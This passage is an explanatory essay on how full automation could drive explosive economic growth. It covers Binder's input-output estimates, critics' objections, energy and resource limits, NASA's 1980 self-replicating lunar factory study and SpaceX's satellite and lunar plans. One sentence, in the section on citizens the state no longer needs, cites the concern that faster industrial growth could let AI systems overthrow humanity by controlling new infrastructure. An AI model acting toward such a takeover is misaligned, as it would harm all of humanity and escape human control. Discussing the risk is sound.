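The first of those methods treats manufacturing as a single lump, but factories also need mines, power stations and buildings. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (Binder, 2026) counts all of these. Damon Binder trained as a physicist and is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation. He uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to record what every industry buys from every other. One entry might give the aluminium used to make a dollar's worth of aircraft, and another might give the electricity used to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

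A hypothetical economy with two industries, steelworks and machine shops, illustrates the calculation. Both use the same kind of machine, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year.

| | To make 1 tonne of steel a year | To make 1 machine a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | None | 10 tonnes |
| Machines kept running | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Suppose there are 100 machines. Fifty of them make 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, which is exactly what the other fifty need to build 100 machines. Ten of the new machines replace worn-out ones and ninety add to the stock, so it grows at a rate of 0.9 a year. New machines start work immediately, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is

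0.693 / 0.9 = 0.77 years, or about nine months

(0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). No other division of the machines gives faster growth. With 20 in the steelworks and 80 in the machine shops, the steelworks make only enough steel for 40 new machines a year, and the growth rate falls to 0.3.

The rate of 0.9 is this economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which it can grow if it reinvests everything. For many industries the same balance is

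x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital needed to grow at the rate g. Only one value of g allows a steady mix in which every industry produces something, and it is the fastest rate that the economy can sustain.

An ordinary economy can't grow like this because it can't manufacture workers. Each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before. If machines also do the work, twice the capital produces twice the output, and the economy grows at the rate

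g = sA − d

where s is the share of output reinvested, A is the yearly output per unit of capital and d is the rate of wear. (This A is a single number, unlike the table in the previous formula.) In the example, A is 1 and d is 0.1, so growth falls from 0.9 to 0.4 if people consume half of the output. Binder lists Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' growth models, among earlier work that agrees with his results.

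### What the American data give

Binder applies the method to 2017 US tables for 398 industries. He assumes that robots and computers replace every worker but that each industry otherwise operates as before. The answer depends on how many hours a week the plants run and on what it costs to replace labour.

| How hard plants run | Growth rate a year, free labour | Central labour cost | Tenfold labour cost | Doubling time, central cost |
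|---|---|---|---|---|
| As surveyed | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| Emergency: round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

The central figure, 0.788 a year at emergency utilisation, gives a doubling time of about ten and a half months. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

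In an economy growing at this rate, machinery would make up 17 percent of output instead of today's 1 percent, and construction nearly 20 percent instead of 5. This difference is the main reason to treat the growth figure with care. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, but the 1950 economy was not very different from the one he had measured. Nobody has tested the method on an economy with such a large share of machinery.

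Robots add little to the cost in the central case. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes that a humanoid costs $30,000, which Binder thinks is plausible if factories produce them like cars. At $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours in a year, it would do about $260,000 worth of work and pay for itself in six weeks. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, according to Binder, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. But the calculation requires a robot that matches a human worker hour for hour, and no current humanoid does. The economy would also take far longer than six weeks to double, because the mines, power stations and factories behind the robot take much longer to reproduce.

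In the same article, Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But in his own table, it cuts the growth rate at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from under eleven months to eighteen. Costs may also be more than ten times higher than he assumes, because his central figure for the computing power needed to match a brain comes from a 2020 estimate with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. Posting as djbinder on the LessWrong forum, he granted that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth strongly, though he did not expect this to last.

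### Ore, oil, waiting and consumption

Binder then adds other costs. At emergency utilisation they reduce the rate as follows.

| Costs included | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.82 years |
| Robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.88 years |
| Doubled costs for mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
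| Part of output consumed | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Worse ores slow growth only slightly, because metal mining is a small part of the economy. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne of metal, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Together, these increases reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02.

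Oil is a bigger problem, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. If oil and gas production needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall to 0.58, and at twenty times it would fall to 0.23. There is enough coal, but burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder gets a growth rate of 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, assuming full electrification and equipment at the prices expected for 2030. At those rates the economy would double about every year and a half. He has since agreed with a reader that four hours of storage would not be enough, so the solar figure is too high unless storage becomes cheaper.

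Construction delays sacrifice more output the faster an economy grows, because materials tied up in an unfinished factory could have been producing more machines. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If structures tie up capital for half a year on average and equipment for about a month, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.66. If structures take two years and equipment six months, it falls to 0.46.

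People also want to consume some of what the economy makes. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half of its output would double every 20 months, and so would the flow of goods to people. He considers this a low rate of reinvestment because rivals would have a strong reason to reinvest more. If two countries start at equal size with a maximum growth rate of 0.8 per year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will be more than twice as large as the second after two years.

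The last rows of the table assume doubled mining and fuel costs, not full electrification. If we start from the solar rate of 0.45 and apply the same proportional cuts for delays and consumption, growth falls to about 0.2 a year, a doubling time of nearly three and a half years. The calculation is crude because the effects interact, but an economy that stops burning fossil fuels and shares its output widely could easily grow at a quarter of the headline rate. That is about 22 percent a year, still roughly one and a half times China's growth rate in its best years.

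### Getting there from today's economy

These rates all describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* models the transition across 71 broader sectors, starting when full automation becomes possible. Binder holds people's consumption at its current level and has an imaginary planner choose where to invest.

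Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because current output is so small compared with what rapid growth needs. Electricity and other utilities, the slowest of the important sectors, take 2.4 years to double at emergency utilisation and about four years with realistic construction delays. If the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. People might not notice any abundance at first. Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machinery and construction crews, which would raise prices and might draw more people into factory work during the boom.

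In this model the number of robots passes 20 million around year four and reaches the hundreds of millions by year eight. If there were 300 million in year eight and the number kept doubling every year, robots would outnumber the world's 8.3 billion people about five years later. They would overtake human workers in total hours worked sooner, in about year ten, because a robot working around the clock works more than four times as many hours as a person. If the number instead started at the 100,000 humanoids that Davidson and Hadshar count and doubled every year, it would reach the human population in 16 or 17 years.

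The count starts when machines can do every job, and nobody knows when that will be. The projection assumes that owners want humanoids. Self-driving excavators and arms bolted to the factory floor would do much of the work, so a fully automated economy might never have more androids than people.

### Older methods, disposable machines and the limit on energy

Binder thinks the doubling time would fall below a year in the long run, because American industry chose its methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, he leaves out of his estimate things that only human workers need, such as offices and drivers' cabs. That alone raises the growth rate to 0.88 a year, with construction delays included. He then assumes cheaper, less durable equipment. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so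 paying for the machine to last that long makes little sense.

He also includes a modest gain from better management. In a typical industry, plants at the 90th percentile produce about 50 percent more per unit of input than the average plant, and he assumes AI could close only about a third of the spread between plants. The resulting gain is far smaller than the threefold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expected from better-run firms.

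The most surprising gain comes from returning to older production methods. Manufacturers have replaced workers with machines for decades, which raises output per worker but ties up more capital for each tonne of product. By Binder's calculation, the von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. With robots as cheap labour, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and far more machinery. If each comparable industry uses the best method from five different years, and the other changes are also made, the rate rises to between 1.7 and 1.8 a year. Binder's overall estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. These gains are less certain than the one-year figure, since nobody has run a 1947 mill with robots or knows how flimsy a machine tool can be.

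Smaller machines might also shorten the doubling time. An engineer commenting on Part 3 argued that most industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, and estimated that a miniature machine shop could double in about five weeks. The shop could later build full-sized machines. He acknowledged that ovens and electric motors do not follow the rule.

Binder next looks at energy to estimate how far better technology could go. Every power system takes energy to build, and it cannot reproduce itself faster than it generates that much energy. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it replaces that energy in ten days, so a fleet of such panels can grow by at most a tenth each day. By his calculation, present solar plants in an all-electric economy would take about 1.6 years to generate as much energy as goes into them.

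Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to turn ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Binder therefore tries to use less material. He designs a solar panel about as thin as the plastic sheeting that farmers lay over crops, made to last one year, with batteries that use iron ore. After accounting for factories and delays, he concludes that such a system could double in ten days to a month.

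That limit applies only to energy supply. Binder accepts that robots and chips might be slower because their supply chains are longer. The design also exists only on paper. One of its battery catalysts has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, but it would need to last a year. At 100 terawatts, about five times humanity's present energy use, the panels would need more caesium and iodine than the world's known reserves contain. Seawater holds more iodine, though, and a different design might avoid caesium.

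### Could it happen, and would it?

Some readers of Binder's first part doubted that the economy could double its production of advanced chips every year, because the factories that make them are very complicated and have long lead times. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital required, and that starting more production earlier could make up for long lead times. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector. The objection is still open, because measuring semiconductor equipment in dollars implies that more spending can always buy more of it, but only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

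Economists more often worry about the tasks that machines can't do, which Jones and Tonetti (2026) call weak links. When tasks complement one another, output depends on the slowest, just as a restaurant with a robot kitchen and one human waiter can serve only as many tables as the waiter can reach. In their model, which they fit to the history of automation, growth accelerates, but output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19 percent higher in 2060. They also find that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, the American private sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023.

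Binder replies that workers can move to the tasks that remain. If people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone could work on that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. This assumes that most people can learn the remaining tasks, which is doubtful if those tasks are hard to automate because they take unusual skill. Still, twentyfold growth is more than four doublings, so a few tasks that machines can't do would not prevent a large expansion. The bigger disagreement is over how quickly machines will take over the other nineteen tasks. Jones and Tonetti infer the pace from history, while Binder's scenario starts with those tasks already automated.

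The same difference explains most of the gap between Binder and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 put AI's contribution to American GDP at about 1 percent over ten years. Binder objects that Acemoglu more or less assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. Both could be right, Acemoglu about the effect of AI with those abilities over a decade and Binder about an economy that needs no workers.

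A more familiar objection is that people would not want to buy so much. The American Enterprise Institute's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* points to the massive rise in consumption that such growth would imply, and a reader of Binder's first part asked who would be buying a car every other day. At first nobody would need to, because a fast-growing economy mostly makes machinery for itself. Binder also estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than three doublings. After that, somebody would need another reason to want more machines. An arms race would provide one, but voters who already had everything they wanted might not have one. Satisfied consumers could therefore limit how large the economy becomes without much slowing its first decade.

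The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises the objection that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much GDP. Binder's figures partly support this. Oil would run short long before GDP reached that level. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent, and he expects the poorest ore in use to contain only 0.15 percent copper by the time the economy is ten times larger. Below about 0.1 percent, copper atoms are bound within ordinary rock, and extracting them takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Industry would have to switch to aluminium, which is plentiful and already carries the current in most overhead lines. Growth on this scale would therefore require different materials, but the shortages need not stop it.

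The same essay argues that much higher growth rates are less plausible because rich countries struggle to sustain even 3 percent. But their workforces grow slowly or not at all, and the scenario depends on removing that constraint.

Governments could also forbid an automated economy. Binder thinks a ban would fail because the profits would be enormous and such an economy could be built almost anywhere, so some country would eventually allow it. He may underestimate governments, since factories need land, power lines and permits, which make them far easier for an inspector to find than a copied program. His fastest construction times also leave out regulatory delays. Even so, a ban would have to hold in every capable country for as long as the technology existed, and any country that broke it would soon be much richer and better armed than the rest.

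Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, and Binder partly concedes this when he writes that a forecast of slow growth is a forecast that full automation won't happen, which "may be right". Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They define explosive growth as world output at least 30 percent above its previous peak within a year. They warn against confidence in their estimate because it comes from applying growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has observed them to work.

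### Citizens the state no longer needs

Moravec pointed to the Gulf monarchies as places where people live contentedly on other people's work. Binder sees such states as a warning, and fears that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Governments have always needed their citizens to pay taxes and to fight, and he thinks this need has done much to make rulers answer to them. Rulers who live off oil can ignore their people, and often do.

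Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so people who already have power can keep it when the state's money comes from elsewhere. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police, courts and army. Binder's automated state would need ever fewer soldiers and no workers to arm them, so a government that ignored an election would need far fewer people to cooperate.

Rivalry between states adds to the danger, because a government that spends heavily on its people falls behind one that reinvests. If an economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Davidson and Hadshar add that faster industrial growth could let AI systems overthrow humanity sooner, because many ways of doing so involve controlling new physical infrastructure.

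Binder does not think any of this is inevitable. He estimates that within a decade or so of full automation, the machines could give every human the living standard of a wealthy American. He expects the obstacles to be political. Because automation would also weaken people's main means of political pressure, he thinks they would need to secure their share while governments still depend on them.

### How many doublings Earth can take

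Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. One percent of that sunlight is 1,200 terawatts, or 60 times present use. Since 2⁶ is 64, an economy that kept using the same energy per unit of output would reach that level in about six doublings. That would take a little over five years at Binder's central rate, or about fifteen years with his slower transition and half of output reinvested.

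An extra 1 percent is 2.4 watts for each square metre of the planet's surface. That is nearly two-thirds of the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and it would eventually warm the world by about 2°C. After three more doublings of the economy, the heating would be eight times as strong.

The limit applies fully to nuclear power, fossil fuels and energy beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add heat only where they are darker than what they cover, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but the land available for them is limited. Binder's thin panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth, leaving nowhere to live or grow food. That is about 300 times present energy use, enough for roughly eight doublings. The 10¹⁴ humanoids that Davidson and Hadshar imagine would need 10,000 terawatts.

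Halving the energy needed for each unit of output lets output double once more without using more energy. Computing may allow many such halvings, but iron and aluminium production allows only about one. A machine economy that kept doubling every year would therefore need to have most of its industry off Earth within a few decades.

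## Factories on the Moon that build more factories

The nearest place for that industry is the Moon, which has minerals, strong sunlight and no life for waste heat to harm. In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a factory that was small enough to land there and could, in theory, build copies of itself, but the team had no customer for it. In February 2026 the rocket company SpaceX announced plans for lunar factories that would make AI satellites in enormous numbers. SpaceX has rockets and wants the satellites, but it has not published a design for the factories.

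### A 100-tonne seed

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), presents the results of the ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara in California. One of the study's teams considered two designs. In one, a factory builds complete copies of itself nearby, much as von Neumann's constructor does. In the other, a seed lands and grows outwards into a larger factory, which can later send off seeds of its own. The team estimated masses and power in detail for the growing seed.

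The seed would take a year to unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc and return the waste to the pit's inner edge, so the factory could spread over the refilled ground.

| Part of the seed | What it does | Mass in tonnes | Power in kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paving robots | Melt soil with focused sunlight to make basalt slabs for the floor | 12 | Up to 10 |
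| Mining robots | Dig, haul, level and fill | 4.4 | Up to 10 |
| Chemical plants | Separate minerals and extract elements with hydrofluoric acid | 15–76 | 380–11,000 |
| Workshops | Cast parts and finish them with lasers; make electronics | 0.1–20 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | Put parts together and install the machines | 6–7 | 56–76 |
| Central computer | Runs the factory | 2.2 | 37 |
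| Solar canopy | Supplies the electricity | 22 | None |
| Radio beacons | Tell the robots where they are | 1 | Not given |

The team chose a seed mass of 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed about that much, and partly because some of the chemical equipment could not shrink much further. It also chose a replication time of one year, then checked whether the seed could make 100 tonnes of its own components in that time. The total came to between 63 and 146 tonnes, so the team tentatively considered the design feasible. It described the seed as a proof of principle and the numbers as crude.

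The power estimate is less certain than the mass estimate. The team's nominal figure was 1.7 megawatts, but its range was 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, almost entirely because nobody knew how much power the chemistry would need. A disc 120 metres across receives about 15 megawatts of sunlight when the Sun is overhead. Solar cells with 15 percent efficiency, which the team assumed for its other design, would turn that into 2.3 megawatts. If the chemistry needed 11 megawatts, the seed would take around five times as long to copy itself, or need a canopy five times as large.

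### The growth schedule

The team calculated growth in two ways. With separate construction, every factory spends a year building its own copy, so the number doubles each working year. With shared construction, new equipment starts helping as soon as it is ready. N factories then finish the next one in 1/N of a year, and the time needed to reach N factories is

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N

which makes the number grow about 2.7-fold each working year.

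| Working years | Calendar years | Factories, separate construction | Tonnes a year | Factories, shared construction | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 1,600 | 83 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 51,200 | 12,367 | 1.2 million |
| 15 | 30 | 16,384 | 1.6 million | 1.8 million | 184 million |
| 18 | 36 | 131,072 | 13 million | 37 million | 3.7 billion |
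| 20 | 40 | 524,288 | 52 million | 272 million | 27 billion |

The team allowed two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the lunar night, which lasts about two weeks. The factories would therefore need 36 calendar years, or 18 working years, to reach an output that the team compared to the whole industrial production of humanity.

Shared construction also assumes that every factory can help build the next one, however far away it is. About three billion seeds would cover the Moon, and long before that most factories would have neighbours on all sides. Growth would then continue only at the edges unless the inner factories could send their output outwards.

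The one-year replication time matters more than either method of counting. Binder's estimate for American industry is also close to a year, but it covers 398 industries that supply one another. The seed has about three tonnes of equipment for making electronics, while a single machine for printing today's most advanced chips weighs more than the whole seed.

### Why the last few percent are the hardest

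The schedule holds only if the factory can make everything it contains. The team separated this requirement, closure, into matter, energy and information.

Storing the instructions for the whole factory looked difficult in 1980. The team estimated that they would take up at most 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes, which now fits on a phone. Working out what the instructions should be is still hard, but people on Earth could direct the robots and decide what to do when something broke unexpectedly, because a radio signal takes less than three seconds to reach the Moon and return. The team accepted this as an alternative to full autonomy.

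Parts are harder, because each missing part needs a machine to make it, and that machine has parts of its own. If each part, including the new ones, adds an average of half a new part, a list of 10,000 parts grows to 20,000. If each adds 0.9, the list grows to 100,000, and at one or more it never ends. The team argued that the list must end somewhere, since the world's industry already makes all its own machines, but conceded that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be. Besides being able to make every part, the factory must make enough of each in time.

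For materials, the team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process. The extraction ratio R for an element is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the finished product, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93 percent. Iron makes up 13 percent of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, so a machine that is half iron needs only about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up 14 parts per million. A machine with just 1 percent copper needs about 750 kilograms of soil.

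If one stream of soil supplies all the elements, the scarcest one determines how much the robots must dig. The team compared three lists of materials:

| Materials to supply | Elements | Soil for each kilogram of product, full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The lunar factory as designed | 18 | 45 kg |
| Typical American consumption, without fuel | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| American industry as a whole | 84 | 2,984 kg |

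In all three cases the factory could supply over 90 percent of its own mass from only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Nearly all the extra digging is for the last few percent. The lunar design does better than American industry because it avoids rare elements, for example by using aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt. But hydrogen and fluorine are scarce in lunar soil, so the plant would have to recover almost all of its hydrofluoric acid.

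Freitas and Gilbreath report that earlier studies of space manufacturing had reached 90 to 96 percent closure, and that engineers called the remainder "vitamin parts". These parts, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, are hard to make but light enough to ship from Earth. The team thought a near-term factory might do better to import 5 to 10 percent of its mass than to pursue full closure.

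Importing 5 percent of the mass from Earth is manageable for one factory but impractical for a million. After ten working years with shared construction, the factories would produce 1.2 million tonnes a year and need about 60,000 tonnes of imports a year. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX reports that it has put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit since 2023, and orbit is much easier to reach than the Moon's surface. Unless the share made on the Moon kept rising, the factories could grow only as fast as the supply flights from Earth.

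### What engineers have shown since

The team proposed four phases of laboratory work. In the first, a robot arm would assemble another arm from finished parts and copy its program into it, and the new arm would have to do the same. The system would next make other products from finished parts, then make the parts themselves from metal bars and sheets, and finally begin with ore and soil. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a remark that the idea had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters". NASA never carried out the programme, though it later paid for a few small studies.

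Others have since managed something like the first phase. In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University built a robot from four motorised cubes that assembled a copy of itself in a couple of minutes. But each cube already contained a motor and a computer, so the robot only had to stack them. RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath, could print about half of its own parts by 2008, not counting nuts and bolts. People still had to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the machine.

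Work on lunar soil has advanced separately. In 2023, the rocket company Blue Origin announced that it had made solar cells and wire from imitation lunar soil, and NASA engineers extracted oxygen from a similar material in a vacuum chamber. These are useful steps towards materials closure, but they took place on Earth with equipment that was not made from soil, and no machine has completed the team's last phase.

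### A million satellites and a "sentient sun"

SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026. *Musk merges SpaceX with xAI* (Forrester, 2026) quotes the statement in which Musk described their combined mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun". He estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. Solar-powered satellites would run AI on onboard chips and send the results to Earth.

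According to Telecompetitor, Musk assumed that satellites launched from Earth would provide 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, so launching a million tonnes a year would add 100 gigawatts a year. He saw a path to one terawatt, ten times as much. Launching a million satellites would be a first step towards a Kardashev II civilisation, one that can use the full power of its star.

Musk looked to the Moon for anything larger. In a statement that SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* reproduces, he wrote that lunar factories could make satellites from local resources and that a mass driver could send 500 to 1,000 terawatts' worth of them into deep space each year. A mass driver is a long track of electromagnets that launches cargo without a rocket. If it accelerated cargo at 100 times Earth's gravity, a track about three kilometres long would be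 enough to reach the Moon's escape speed of 2.4 kilometres a second. A satellite producing 100 watts per kilogram could generate as much energy in eight hours as its launch used.

A few days later Musk announced on X that SpaceX had shifted its focus to "a self-growing city on the Moon" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away*, 2026). He thought SpaceX might achieve this in under ten years. "Self-growing" suggests something like the NASA seed, but Musk has given no seed mass, list of machines or replication time to compare with NASA's.

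### Where the project stands in late 2026

SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in January for permission to launch up to a million satellites. The FCC granted it on 25 November 2026, with conditions. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists them. SpaceX must have the first satellite of its Starmind network in service by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040. It must also file a final plan for limiting debris before using orbits above 600 kilometres.

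The licence covers satellites around Earth, not lunar factories, and SpaceX may launch fewer than the million it allows. HeadTopics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026) notes that operators sometimes request more satellites than they intend to launch, to keep their options open. Only about 17,000 satellites are now in orbit, and just over 11,000 of them are part of SpaceX's Starlink.

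Amazon, which is building a rival network, told the FCC that deployment could take centuries. The agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, replied that Amazon should worry about its own launches. Amazon is right about the present pace. SpaceX took more than seven years to build up Starlink, and at that rate a million satellites would take over 600 years. If SpaceX only just met the second-to-last deadline, it would have to add nearly 700 satellites a day for two years to meet the last one.

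SpaceX is relying on Starship, its large reusable rocket, which was still making test flights in November 2026. In its stock market filing in May, the company said it planned to begin deploying AI satellites as early as 2028. SpaceX also warned investors that the orbital and lunar projects depend on unproven technology and might not be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Companies have to disclose such risks and have legal reasons to be thorough, so the warning is only weak evidence that SpaceX privately doubts the plan.

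SpaceX has told investors that it is aiming for an uncrewed lunar landing in March 2027, according to KSL's *SpaceX to prioritize building self-growing city on moon, Musk says*. Nearly everything in the NASA design would still remain to be done after that landing.

### Heat, radiation, repairs and launch costs

In April 2026, the US Government Accountability Office named heat and collisions as significant challenges for orbital data centres. A satellite can lose heat to the vacuum of space only by radiating it. A radiator panel at 60°C sheds about 1.25 kilowatts per square metre if it radiates from both sides, so cooling 100 kilowatts of chips takes at least 80 square metres of radiator. Powering them takes about 300 square metres of solar panels.

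Nothing in physics prevents this, but the satellite is supposed to weigh one tonne. That allows 2.6 kilograms for each square metre of panel and radiator, even if the chips, pumps and frame weigh nothing. The original solar wings of the International Space Station weigh over a tonne each and deliver about 30 kilowatts. Newer arrays are several times lighter, so Musk's figure may be achievable, but it leaves very little spare mass.

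Radiation can flip bits and permanently damage circuits. The Next Web points out that radiation-hardened chips are generations behind ordinary ones, and that running three copies of every calculation and taking a majority vote would triple the hardware. Some evidence suggests that ordinary chips can tolerate the radiation. In 2025 Google put one of its AI processors in a proton beam, and problems appeared only at nearly three times the dose expected from five years in orbit. Occasional errors also matter less in a chatbot's answer than in a spacecraft's steering.

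Repair is a more serious difficulty. On Earth, technicians routinely replace failed and outdated equipment, but in orbit each replacement needs a launch or a robot. Musk says the satellites will need little maintenance. In practice this means replacing a whole satellite when it fails, which moves maintenance costs into the launch budget. If satellites last five years, a company that launches 100 gigawatts a year will stop growing at 500 gigawatts, because all its new satellites will replace old ones.

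The scheme therefore depends on cheap launches. Falcon 9, the rocket SpaceX uses now, costs customers about $4,000 per kilogram. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, launching a gigawatt of satellites would cost $40 billion, about as much as a gigawatt AI data centre on Earth, chips included. The electricity saved over five years would be worth only $2.6 billion at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, enough to pay for launches at about $260 per kilogram. SpaceX pays less than its customers do, and orbital computing would also save on land and grid connections, but launch costs probably have to fall at least tenfold before the idea makes commercial sense.

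Scientific American reports that SpaceX's leaked schedule for a crewed lunar landing in 2028 would require a 99 percent cut in launch costs and a flight every four and a half hours. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell told the magazine he expects Starship to work, but not as quickly as some of SpaceX's fans think. George Sowers, a rocket engineer, worried about Starship's repeated engine failures and had doubts about the refuelling in orbit that a lunar mission needs.

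According to SpaceDaily, Musk described a still higher target of hourly launches, each carrying 200 tons. SpaceX launched roughly once every other day in 2025. Even hourly flights would lift less than two million tonnes a year, and reaching one terawatt a year from Earth would take a launch about every ten minutes.

### From one terawatt to a thousand

The lunar plan is up to a thousand times larger again. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, 500 to 1,000 terawatts of satellites a year would weigh 5 to 10 billion tonnes. The mass drivers would have to launch as much as 300 tonnes off the Moon every second, and the factories would make several times more material each year than all the world's steelworks. At the upper figure, one year's launches would add fifty times the power humanity now uses.

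No fleet of rockets could deliver enough ready-made factories for this. But on the NASA team's growth schedule, output would reach 10 billion tonnes a year after 19 working years, or 38 calendar years, with shared construction, and after about 55 calendar years with separate construction. So a self-replicating factory could eventually reach Musk's figure, if someone could build one that matched the 1980 assumptions. Both schedules are far longer than the "less than ten years" he gives for a lunar city, though he hasn't said when the mass drivers would reach full output.

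At this scale the vitamin parts become the main obstacle. Even if SpaceX could send to the Moon the 10 million tonnes a year that Musk hopes to launch into Earth orbit, that would be only 0.1 percent of the satellites' mass. Closure would have to be at least 99.9 percent, compared with 90 to 96 percent in the studies the NASA team cited.

Chips might barely fit within that allowance. An AI processor that uses a kilowatt contains perhaps five grams of silicon, so the hundred processors in a one-tonne satellite need half a kilogram of silicon, or 0.05 percent of the satellite's mass. Lunar factories would then have to make everything else, including the circuit boards.

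But someone still has to make the chips. SpaceX and the car maker Tesla plan a plant on Earth called Terafab that would produce one terawatt of computing hardware a year, though Electrek (2026) describes their agreement as a general framework with no binding terms. Launching 1,000 terawatts a year would take a thousand Terafabs, and Musk presented even one as the world's largest semiconductor facility. The alternative is to make advanced chips on the Moon, but that is the part of closure the NASA team was most willing to leave to Earth.

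### One percent of the Sun

Musk wrote that the lunar launches would harness "a non-trivial percentage" of the Sun's power. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so 1 percent is 3.8 × 10²⁴ watts. At a constant 1,000 terawatts (10¹⁵ watts) a year, reaching that would take

3.8 × 10²⁴ / 10¹⁵ = 3.8 × 10⁹ years

or 3.8 billion years, not much less than the present age of the Earth. Counting all the sunlight that strikes the panels, and not just the quarter or so that they turn into electricity, still gives about a billion years. Both figures assume that the satellites never wear out. If each lasted five years, the total would level off at 5,000 terawatts, about a hundred-billionth of the Sun's output.

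No constant launch rate can therefore achieve what Musk promised. The factories would have to keep multiplying after they reached 1,000 terawatts a year. If their output then doubled every year and the satellites lasted long enough, they would supply 1 percent of the Sun's power after about 31 more years. With the NASA team's doubling time of two calendar years, it would take about 61 years.

The factories would also need a vast amount of material. At the 100 kilowatts per tonne Musk has proposed, satellites supplying 3.8 × 10²⁴ watts would weigh 3.8 × 10²² kilograms, just over half the Moon's mass. The factories would have to take apart most of the Moon or find another world to mine. Much thinner collectors would need less material.

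## Self-copying probes and expansion to other galaxies

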